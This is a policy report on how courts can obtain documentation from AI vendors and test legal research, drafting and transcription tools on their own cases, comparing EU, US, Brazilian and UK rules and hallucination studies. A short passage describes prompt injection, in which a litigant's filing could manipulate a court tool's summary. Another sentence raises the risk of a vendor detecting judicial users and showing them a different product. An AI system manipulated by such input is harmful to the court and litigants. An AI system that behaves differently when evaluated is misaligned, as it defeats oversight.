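M-26-04 contains the clearer list, but its purpose is to check for truthfulness and ideological bias. Whether a tool suits the agency's work is the subject of M-25-22, which leaves the list open. An agency buying a legal research tool for immigration judges could use M-26-04's truth-seeking principle to ask how the vendor prevents fabricated citations and whether the product shows its sources. It could also ask for scores in several languages, which M-26-04 expressly treats as necessary in some cases. A request for error rates by the applicant's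 nationality would fit better under M-25-22, as part of the impact assessment.

M-25-22 and M-26-04 also differ in scope. M-25-22 leaves out common commercial products in which AI is only one feature, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. M-26-04 has no such exception and requires agencies to request information about language models inside other software. An AI assistant in ordinary office software might therefore fall under M-26-04 alone. A tool that scores the risk of reoffending without using a language model would normally fall under M-25-22 alone, unless the agency chose to apply M-26-04 as well. M-26-04 does exempt models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence, although agencies should still examine them before use.

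Like M-25-21, both memoranda bind executive agencies, including the immigration courts, but not the federal judiciary or state courts. A state court can copy OMB's lists into its own solicitation, but a vendor that refuses to answer does not break any federal rule.

### Brazil's duties fall on the court

Article 13 of the National Council of Justice's resolution requires documentation for high-risk tools before a court puts them into production. The documentation must explain in plain language how the system works and which decisions went into its development. It must cover all relevant stages of the system's life and be updated whenever the system evolves. A separate explanation must set out the system's aims and intended results in terms users can understand.

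Where technically possible, the training and test data must also represent the people the system will affect and the setting where the court will use it. The system must automatically keep records that let the court check its accuracy and detect discriminatory results. The results should be explainable where feasible. Trade secrets should be respected as long as the vendor provides the minimum transparency the resolution requires.

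The article does not require the vendor to write any of this. Its chapter opens with the duties of the court that develops or contracts for the tool, so a court that buys one must obtain whatever it cannot write itself. The plain-language requirement is an advantage over the European file because judges and staff are among the intended readers.

Brazil bans private language models for high-risk purposes, so Article 13 will rarely produce documents about commercial language models. It applies mainly to tools that courts build themselves and to other kinds of purchased products, such as facial recognition software.

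Article 20 of the resolution requires generative AI systems contracted by Brazilian courts to provide "updated documentation and bibliographic references, whenever available". In the English text, "whenever available" could apply to both the documentation and the references, or only to the references. If it applies to both, a vendor that has written no documentation would not have to provide any.

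Under other articles, any Brazilian court that uses AI must account publicly for the system's performance and risks of error, which it can hardly do without figures from the vendor or its own tests. It must also deposit the tool's source code and other components with the National Council of Justice. If licences prevent this, the court must instead list the language models, databases and other elements in the tool, with their versions and suppliers. Brazilian courts therefore have a firm reason to demand a list of components from vendors, which European instructions for use need not contain.

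### Questions and guidelines without legal force

The British government's policy note on AI disclosure in procurement, *PPN 017* (2025), is mostly about how companies write their bids. It applies to central departments, other national public bodies and executive agencies, including HM Courts & Tribunals Service, which runs the courts of England and Wales. The note updates a November 2023 policy to match new procurement law without changing the policy's substance.

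The note offers three example questions that a buyer may include in a tender. The first two are alternative ways to ask whether the bidder used AI to write its bid and checked the result for errors. The third asks whether the product or service itself uses AI, and if so, how. Buyers should not score the answers to these questions, but they may ask other questions about AI that are relevant to the contract and score those answers. In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, a commentary on the previous version of the note, Sanchez-Graells finds that that version's main concern seems to be hallucination.

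The third question can still expose AI that a buyer did not know it was getting. In the note's example, a public body compares video conferencing products on call quality and the number of users. One product also transcribes or translates meetings with generative AI, and its supplier might use the recordings to train other models. A court that buys software for remote hearings faces the same risk. But a supplier could truthfully answer "yes, for live transcription" without telling the court how accurate the transcripts are. The court would have to write its own follow-up questions.

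Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, launched the guidelines on 4 December 2025. They contain 15 principles, with recommendations for both judicial organisations and individual judges. The recommendations run from procurement and design to evaluation after deployment, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. They cover transparency, auditability, information security and who is responsible for what.

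According to Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, UNESCO advises courts to take specific measures to protect personal and confidential data when an outside company developed the system. The guidelines are not binding and are meant as a reference for national and local rules. Many judges would apparently like something stronger, since a strong majority of respondents to a UNESCO survey described by CADE saw a need for mandatory rules and guidance. The guidelines may be most useful to courts that no binding rule covers, such as American state courts, because they give a purchasing officer an international text to cite when a vendor asks why the court wants so much documentation.

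### The rules compared

The table compares what the binding rules and the British note require. "Not listed" means the rule does not mention the information, but the buyer can still ask for it.

| | EU, high-risk tools | US, M-26-04 | US, M-25-22 | Brazil | UK, PPN 017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures | Yes, with the measure used | Often, as benchmark scores on a card | Encouraged, as documents for tracking performance | Court must report performance publicly | Not listed |
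| Failure conditions | Yes, if known or foreseeable | Often, as risks on a card | Not listed | Court must report risks of error publicly | Not listed |
| Training data | "When appropriate"; details in the authorities' file | Often a summary of the training process | Not listed | High-risk: documents must cover development | Not listed |
| Performance for groups | "When appropriate"; also in the authorities' file | Only across languages, on the longer list | Not listed, but may be needed for the impact assessment | High-risk: records must help detect discrimination | Not listed |
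| Changes by third parties | Vendor's changes to an outside model, in the authorities' file only | Vendor's added controls, on the longer list | Not listed | Court must name models and versions if it cannot deposit them | Not listed |
| Binding? | Yes, on vendors, from December 2027 | Yes, on agencies, until December 2027 | Yes, on agencies, but much is only encouraged | Yes, on courts | No, the questions are optional |
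| Applies to courts? | Yes | Only immigration courts and others within the executive | Only immigration courts and others within the executive | Yes | Yes, through the agency that runs them |

The European instructions for use come closest to what a court needs, because the deployer receives them and they must state the system's accuracy and the conditions under which it may fail. The American lists cover more purchases, since M-26-04 applies to a language model whatever the agency uses it for. Transcription software, for example, is normally outside the European high-risk class, so a European court that buys it has no right to instructions for use. An American agency must at least request the card if the software contains a language model.

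### What none of the rules requires

No rule in the table prescribes a common measure of accuracy for court tools, so vendors can report true figures that buyers cannot compare. A court can solve this by stating in the tender how bidders must count errors. For example, it can require them to report citations that do not exist separately from citations that exist but do not support the text.

A vendor also does not have to supply results from the buyer's own cases. M-25-22 goes furthest by telling agencies to test proposed products where practicable, but the agencies then do most of the testing themselves. A European vendor could meet Article 13 with figures from another country's judgments, as long as the instructions are correct about the accuracy the deployer can expect.

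The vendor also owes no documents to the parties in a case. A litigant who wants to know how often a tool misreads evidence cannot request the instructions for use under Article 13 or the model card under M-26-04. Brazil offers a partial substitute by giving the bar association and public defenders access to audit and monitoring reports, but these come from the courts, not the vendor.

Perhaps the most useful missing document is a record of the errors that other customers have found. Suppose one court discovers that a research tool regularly presents overturned judgments as good law. If the vendor knows about the problem, European law requires it to disclose the circumstances that make the tool less accurate, but not the complaint or how often the error occurred. The American and British lists do not include complaints at all. Brazilian courts must report harmful incidents to the national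 committee within 72 hours, but the vendor does not have to tell the next court that asks for a quotation. A court elsewhere can ask about known errors in its tender, or call a court that already uses the tool.

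## How far vendor documentation can be relied on

A court can obtain every document it is entitled to and still misjudge a tool, because vendors choose what to measure and how to describe the results. Independent tests of legal research tools are the best check on vendors' claims. The most thorough test is from 2024 and its error rates are out of date, but it shows how a vendor's claim can be literally true and still mislead a buyer.

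### "Hallucination-free" in 2024

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two dominant American legal publishers, both claimed that their first AI research tools had largely dealt with hallucination. A Thomson Reuters executive said that Westlaw's tool cut hallucination "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Both tools used *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the tool searches a legal database and a language model then writes an answer from the documents found. Neither company published test results to support its claims.

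For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these products between March and May 2024. They publicly registered the questions beforehand so that they could not later drop any that gave unwelcome results. Eighty questions covered general legal research, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

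The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, did not address the question or gave no sources.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | More than 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
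| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

Much of the gap between claim and result comes from how "hallucination-free" is defined. Lexis+ AI's citations met the narrowest definition because they linked to real documents. But in one answer it presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid, citing the state supreme court decision that had struck it down. Because the linked case was real and concerned the right statute, a judge would have had to read it to discover the mistake.

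The researchers designed the questions to expose errors that retrieval does not prevent, so these figures do not measure everyday use. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for at least one mistake. The products have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025.

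### Tests since then

In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a legal research test of 200 questions about American law. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) reports that large law firms helped develop the questions and that practising lawyers also answered them. Accuracy made up half the score, and the rest depended on whether the answer had valid sources and was clear enough to send to a client. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT all outscored the lawyers. According to Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*, the specialist tools scored close to ChatGPT overall but beat it by six points on sources.

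The products that courts are most likely to buy are missing from these results. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. vLex, another large vendor, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor, possibly vLex, took part but did not want its results made public.

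The Thomson Reuters page *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* promotes an earlier Vals study that included CoCounsel, so the company is not against such tests in general. That study covered tasks such as summarising documents and left legal research for later, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. If vendors can choose which tests to enter and which results to release, the published scores will tend to overstate how well their tools perform. A court could ask each bidder to list every outside evaluation it has entered, including those whose results it withheld.

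There is evidence that the newer products still make errors, but not of how often they do. *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. This kind of error is common in court matters involving AI hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 such matters, 933 of which include a real authority that does not support the point.

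The most detailed recent figures come from systems that researchers built themselves. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of a search method and a language model on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code in French. With the best combination, GPT-5 and keyword search, about 20% of answers on data protection and 8% of those on the civil code contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The worst systems, which used a small open model, made such errors in nearly half their answers on one of the two subjects. All four language models tested are now old, so current products may well do better.

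The error rate in the study also depends heavily on whether one counts answers or claims. The best system got 20% of its data protection answers at least partly wrong, but only about 1.5% of the claims in them, because a typical answer contained 18 claims. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number. The rate per answer is more useful to a judge, who has to find the one wrong claim among the 18.

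### What developers leave blank

The vendor's claims rest partly on what the developer discloses about the underlying model. The main measure of this disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems. A developer earns a point for disclosing the information, even if it is unflattering.

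The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models Learned Hand combines in its court product, were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and much of the fall since then may come from changes in the method. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and the researchers had to search for public information on the other six. Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The index is good evidence that disclosure is low, but it doesn't reliably show how far disclosure has fallen.

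Developers disclose least about their training data, their computing resources, who uses their models and the effects of that use. They are much better at publishing documents they would want for legal reasons anyway. All 13 developers publish terms of use, a list of permitted and prohibited uses, and a log of changes to the model.

For a court, the most important omission is the overlap between training data and test questions, which can inflate benchmark scores. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses it. Outsiders can partly check for this overlap by removing case names and citations from the questions. Demir did this with a well-known legal benchmark and concluded that the models knew much of the case law but did not rely on that knowledge to answer.

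### Audits of the cards themselves

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards had no common layout, and usage information appeared under 97 different headings. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) examined ten cards more closely and also found an imbalance, with much about capabilities and reliability but little about fairness or explainability.

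Mamirov and colleagues then used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models. Hallucination was one of the largest gaps, and the 50 models lost 124 of the 200 points available for documenting it. Automated scoring can miss a document or misjudge its depth, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

xAI is near the top of one scoring system, the *Atlas*, with about 80%, but joint last in the other, the Stanford index. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the *Atlas* score, while the index has far more questions about training data and business practices. The two projects also assessed different versions of xAI's model. A court can therefore learn very little from a transparency score in a vendor's bid unless the vendor also shows which questions the score covers.

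### The benchmark differs from the court's work

Even a complete and accurate model card can mislead a court, most obviously when the developer tested the model on an easier or different task. Legal benchmarks usually include the right answer among the options, but in real research there may be no authority for the point, and a good tool should report that.

Demir used CaseHOLD, a benchmark built from American court opinions, to test how models respond when the correct answer is missing. Each of its 5,314 questions shows a passage that cites a case, and the model must choose which of five holdings the case stands for. Demir removed the correct holding from 1,670 questions, replaced it with a similar one from another case, and added the option "none of these" to every question. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six ordinary language models tested, had scored 88% on the original benchmark.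 When the correct holding was missing, it chose a wrong one 38% of the time. The worst model did so 86% of the time.

These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. Even so, a buyer who saw the 88% on a card would have had no warning of the 38%. A more cautious tool is not necessarily better. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding only 30% of the time, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the questions that had one.

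Accuracy results for one kind of law may not apply to another. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that language models got about 15% of references to legislation wrong, but 67% of references to precedents. A court whose cases depend on precedent would learn little from a combined figure.

Who asks the question also matters. In the study by Das and colleagues, questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer hallucinations than those written from a citizen's. This is a concern for public chatbots like the one in Alaska, whose users may not know the legal name of their problem. A court's self-help chatbot also has to explain the law and direct people to local services. In November 2026 Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures reported on 23 models that might guide people with civil legal problems. According to EconoTimes'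 *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), the models were better at explaining the law than at local referrals, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria.

### The card describes the model, not the product

A component the vendor adds to a model, such as a search system, can change the error rate more than switching models does. Das and colleagues ran the same models with keyword search and with search that matches meaning. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

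| Model | Subject | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Data protection | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | Civil code | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | Data protection | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | Civil code | 8% | 22% |

Search by meaning improved GPT-4's results but worsened GPT-5's. A vendor that tuned its search for GPT-4 and then switched to GPT-5 could have made its product worse, even if GPT-5's model card looked better in every respect. Nobody could have predicted this from separate documents on the model and the search method, so someone had to test the two together.

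Published documents rarely cover both the model and the components around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most system cards concentrate on the underlying model and leave out components such as access controls and logging. The gap is well documented for *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had their own system card, and the developers of 25 had published no internal safety results.

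The index leaves out agents that do only legal work, so it does not measure court products directly. But it includes general business platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which institutions can use to build their own agents. This type of product had the most gaps, with 66% of its safety entries empty. The makers of these platforms tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. Such a certificate can reassure a court that the vendor stores case files properly, but it does not show that the tool reads them correctly.

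### The model changes after the card is written

Developers update their models often, and the documentation tends to lag behind. Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely update it after major changes in capability, training or safety measures. According to *Blueprints of Trust*, only a few documentation cards keep a running record of failures and fixes after release.

An outdated card may understate the rate of errors that matter to courts, because newer models are not always better at avoiding them. Demir cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, although it was the more capable model overall.

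All 13 developers in the Stanford index publish change logs, which can alert a vendor to an update. The logs do not show how the update affects a court's drafting tool, so the vendor has to test the tool again. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the test date and the exact version of the product and model. The court also needs to know about later changes, and the contract should cover this.

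### The vendors' case for saying less

Vendors have reasonable objections to fuller documentation, including security. *Prompt injection* attacks exploit the fact that language models can mistake text in a document for an instruction. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents they studied. A litigant who knew a court tool's system prompt and filters could more easily write a filing that manipulates its summary. This is a good reason to show such details only to the court, in confidence, but not to withhold error rates, which would be of little help to an attacker.

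Developers also worry about competitors and lawsuits. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their training data, and that companies may regard their computing as a competitive advantage. The three highest scorers in the index all focus on business customers, which casts doubt on one company's reason for declining to take part, that this sort of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, business-focused developers earned around five times as many points as the rest on data, labour and computing. However, none of the three highest scorers makes the most capable models, so they may have less to lose from disclosure.

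Cost is a stronger objection, at least for small vendors. Good documentation takes dedicated staff, and the information is often scattered across engineering, safety and communications teams. Legal answers are especially expensive to evaluate because a lawyer has to read each one and check its sources. A start-up cannot reasonably repeat this work for every court that asks for a quote. But some tests are cheap. At the prices Demir paid, running the whole original CaseHOLD benchmark on Gemini 3.8 Flash costs about $3.50, so a vendor could repeat a test like it after every update. It could reserve evaluation by lawyers for major releases and give all its customers the same report.

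Vendors can also object that outside tests are unfair because products improve quickly. They are right that nobody should judge CoCounsel or Protégé by the 2024 results for earlier products, but vendors control access to the current versions. When Magesh and colleagues did their study, Thomson Reuters had sold Westlaw's AI tool to law firms but had not made it generally available to researchers. A vendor that considers the published figures out of date can release newer ones, with the questions and scoring method, or let the court test the product on its own cases before it signs a contract.

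## Testing a tool on the institution's own cases

In a local test, an institution runs a tool on its own cases before anyone relies on it. Institutions usually use closed cases, because the tool's mistakes on them harm nobody. The test can measure the tool's error rate on the institution's own mix of documents, languages and case types, which vendors' benchmarks leave out. It needs a few hundred cases and a good deal of lawyers' time, and the institution has to settle most of the design before it sees any results.

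### Setting up the test

The court first chooses a task narrow enough to grade. "Helps judges with motions" is too broad, since a tool may summarise a motion well but cite the wrong authority. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant they designed with judges and staff of the Los Angeles County Superior Court. It checks requests for default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant does not respond. In every case, the plaintiff was a company that buys old consumer debts. The researchers divided the review into seven requirements, such as proof of who now owns the debt, and split these into yes-or-no questions.

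The court should then draw cases at random from a recent period. If staff choose them, they may pick tidy files, and the test will overstate how well the tool handles scanned exhibits and files with missing pages. A tool cannot be tested on the cases used to adjust it, so Worledge and colleagues used 20 of their 188 cases for development and kept the other 168 for evaluation. Recent, unpublished rulings are the safest material, because a language model may have been trained on older published ones.

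Some questions with false premises are worth including in the test. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) had a model answer questions like those judges had asked in a real appeal. When one question contained an invented holding, the model accepted it and argued from it. A judge who misremembers a case could ask such a question by accident. The court should count these results separately, since they would distort the overall error rate.

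Before anyone runs the tool, the court has to write down what counts as an error. For draft rulings, errors might include citing cases that do not exist, citing real cases that do not support the point, misstating facts and omitting arguments. The court also has to rank errors by severity. Worledge and colleagues separated defects that should prevent a judgment, inconsistencies that should reduce its amount, and errors the plaintiff could fix by amending the complaint.

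The court's own past decisions may be an unreliable answer key for testing a tool, because some of them may be wrong. The Los Angeles court had granted default judgment in all 188 cases, but the researchers found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, 10% should have ended in a smaller sum, and 32% needed an amendment first. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, so trained law students relabeled every case for the researchers.

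Even careful human work can be incomplete. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed federal officials whom the president could remove only for cause. Ho and Martin report that an AI research system found 93% of them in under an hour, plus at least eight others that plausibly belonged on the list. A test that used his list as the answer key would have counted those eight as mistakes.

Two people should grade each output independently, without knowing whether a tool or a person produced it, and a third should settle disagreements. The raw agreement rate can mislead. In Los Angeles, reviewers agreed 92% of the time on whether the plaintiff had proved the balance of the debt. But most cases met this requirement, so the reviewers would have agreed about 84% of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.50. The researchers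 therefore collected a third set of labels and used the majority label.

Software can do some of the grading. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that AI agents are getting better at checking citations but still make mistakes and cannot verify cases they have no access to. A court with full access to the law reports could have an agent check the citations first, then have a person review those it flags and a random sample of those it clears.

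The results mean little without a comparison to current practice. A tool that makes errors in 4% of drafts may be an improvement if staff make them in 8%. The fairest method is to randomly assign staff to work on the same cases with or without the tool, and to count the time they spend checking its output.

Finally, the court decides in advance which results will end the project. It needs a fixed sample size and a pass mark for the test, and a separate rule for halting any live pilot, such as stopping after one fabricated citation in an issued order. If a team checks the results after every batch and stops testing as soon as the tool seems good enough, it will approve too many bad tools, because even a poor tool can do well for a while by chance.

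The court also needs somewhere to run the test. Ho and Martin propose a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges and staff can compare models. Stanford University runs a similar environment for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. Judicial control helps guard against the risk that a vendor could recognise judicial users and give them a different product. Uber once showed police regulators a fake version of its app, with cars that never arrived. At a minimum, a court should test the same version its staff will use.

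### What a sample can show

If the tool writes 300 drafts and the graders find no fabricated citation, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean drafts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a court that wants 95% confidence can only rule out rates above about 1%. The *rule of three* approximates this upper limit as 3/*n* after *n* clean drafts, so 30 clean drafts would only rule out rates above about 10%.

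This calculation assumes that the drafts are independent of one another and a random sample of the work the tool will do, and that graders spot every fabricated citation. If graders miss one in five, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Ten drafts from one case file provide less evidence than ten drafts from ten files, because a single unusual document may cause all the errors.

If the graders find six drafts with a fabricated citation among the 300, the best estimate of the tool's rate of such drafts is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. For a court that produces 10,000 drafts a year, that is roughly 70 to 430 drafts with a fabricated citation.

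A pass mark has to allow for this uncertainty. A court that wants to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2% can accept at most one error in 300 drafts. But a tool with a true error rate of 1% would fail this test about four times in five, so a court that does not want to reject good tools needs a larger sample.

Comparing groups takes even more cases. Suppose a transcription tool makes a serious error in 5% of passages from native speakers and 10% of passages from people with a foreign accent. The court would need about 430 passages from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 from each group, it would miss the difference about three times in four. This calculation assumes the passages are independent, so they should come from different speakers. Few courts have that many recordings for every group, but courts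 that use the same product could pool theirs.

The last step is to estimate how many errors human reviewers will miss. At a 2% error rate, 10,000 drafts include 200 with a fabricated citation. If reviewers catch four in five, 40 remain. The estimate assumes that reviewers are as careful in daily work as they were in the test. If they catch only three in five, 80 remain.

### Rules that require an assessment first

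Several rules require public bodies to assess an AI tool's impact, but few require them to measure its errors. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, a court or other public body must assess a high-risk tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This duty starts in December 2027 for court tools, along with the other high-risk rules. The assessment must describe how the court will use the tool, how often and for how long, who it is likely to affect and what harm they risk. It must also cover human oversight and what the court will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The court reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, using a template from the EU's AI Office.

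Article 27 does not require the court to run the tool on any cases. The court can describe the risks from the vendor's instructions for use, and for similar uses it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the vendor. It could therefore comply in full without knowing the tool's error rate on the court's own files.

The American memorandum M-25-21 is stricter about testing. For high-impact uses, federal agencies must test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results. An agency without access to the model or its code must test it another way, such as by sending queries and studying the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the expected benefits, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review it. But the memorandum sets no sample size or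 maximum error rate, so an agency could call a very small trial a test.

In Brazil, Article 14 of the resolution requires a court to assess the impact of any high-risk tool it develops or contracts for. The National Council of Justice treats the assessment as a continuous process, with regular audits and corrections. Where possible, the court should involve the bar, prosecutors and public defenders, who are likely to see errors that judges miss. It must also publish the findings. A court that finds discriminatory bias in a tool and cannot remove it must discontinue the tool.

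California has the most specific testing requirement, but it covers only pretrial risk tools, which estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence if released before trial. Section 1320.35 of the state's Penal Code, added in 2019, required local pretrial agencies to validate these tools by July 2021 and at least every three years after. Validation means using scientifically accepted methods to measure a tool's accuracy and reliability, and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. The law does not apply to research and drafting tools like Learned Hand.

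An agency that tests a tool on its own cases can check the predictions only for defendants whom the court released. If judges detain most defendants with high scores, the agency cannot learn how many of those detained would have returned to court. It can report how well the tool ranks the defendants who were released, but that result may not apply to those who were detained.

CEPEJ's guidelines are not binding, but they give courts an order in which to introduce generative AI. Before the first phase, a court audits its readiness, trains staff and sets up an oversight committee. It then moves through three phases:

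- **Administrative support:** the tool extracts names, dates and amounts from documents, helps with workload and case allocation, answers simple procedural questions or transcribes recordings after a hearing.
- **Analysis and routine drafting:** the tool drafts standard documents, identifies disputed issues or checks the formal requirements of an appeal. Courts should run A/B tests, which compare work done with and without the tool, and check decisions for bias.
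- **Advanced support:** the tool suggests case law, summarises judgments and eventually proposes drafts in highly standardised procedures. Each step needs separate approval and a plan for reversing it.

CEPEJ recommends piloting generative AI in simple cases with only documentary evidence, such as payment orders, small claims and standard fines. In matters that involve children, fundamental rights or detention, it should provide only technical support. The Los Angeles contract's plan to test the Learned Hand tool on criminal motions does not meet that standard.

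The phases in CEPEJ's guidelines are sensible, but the measurements come too late. In the first phase, CEPEJ asks courts to track workload, user satisfaction and the time staff take to adapt, but not accuracy. A tool that copies the wrong amount into a payment order could score well on all three measures. The guidelines also require a "positive evaluation" before the third phase without defining one, so each court must set its own threshold.

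### What courts have measured and published

The Los Angeles default judgment study is the most useful published test of a court tool because it compared people working with the tool to people working without it. Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes using material designed with a court attorney, and randomly gave some of them access to the tool. For each requirement, the tool recommended an answer and showed the supporting passage in the case file.

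Average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, and students spent 26% less time on each requirement. The table shows how many defects each group caught, calculated from the published rates.

| Type of defect | Defects in the sample | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Plaintiff could amend | 44 | 38 | 39 |

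The two groups differed by a single case on the most serious defects. Much of the overall gain came from students with the assistant wrongly rejecting fewer valid requests. The study is good evidence that the tool saves time and improves average accuracy, but weak evidence that it prevents the worst judgments. A court that cares most about rare, serious errors should add cases that contain them to its test.

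The setting also differed from real work. The students had up to ten minutes for each case and a checklist that court staff do not have. Even without the assistant, they were stricter than the court. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The researchers had built the tool they evaluated, and it ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. They plan a year-long study with the court.

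Other courts could easily copy their test for bias. They took 155 cases, replaced the defendants' names with names that people associate with different races and genders, and ran the tool again. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The test changes only names, so it would miss bias that depends on a person's address or purchases.

The same court has released far less about Learned Hand. In a press release, Learned Hand says the court put it "through a rigorous evaluation". The court told CalMatters that it evaluates the tool every quarter against what it expects of law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but it gave no error rate or pass mark. Riverside's court executive said there were no set criteria for expanding its pilot, because the question for now was whether the tool helps staff at all. Riverside gave no figures either, and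 the company had published none by May 2026.

British courts have also described success without reporting error rates. HM Courts & Tribunals Service finished testing AI transcription in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber in early 2025, and according to Solicitor News the government described the result as "strong accuracy". Another tribunal could not use that phrase to decide whether the tool suits its own hearings. The Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit reports that the chamber's judges take fewer notes by hand and prepare decisions faster. For a related pilot in the probation service, it reports a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. Neither figure measures accuracy, so both could be correct even if the transcripts regularly contained serious errors, such as a missing "not".

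In March 2026 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told Parliament that her department had not published an estimate of the time saved by transcribing hearings with AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026). She said that an evaluation of efficiency, quality and user experience would inform any expansion. A newer study in the Crown Court should be more informative, because it will examine whether the ministry's own tool can meet the required accuracy standards, according to Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records*. Checking the transcripts requires the original recordings, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told New Law Journal that courts should keep the audio. It said that such research should also assess fairness and confidentiality.

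*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani case law, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and only a general course on law and technology. The control group took the general course without the tool. The researchers estimate that a district court with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly.

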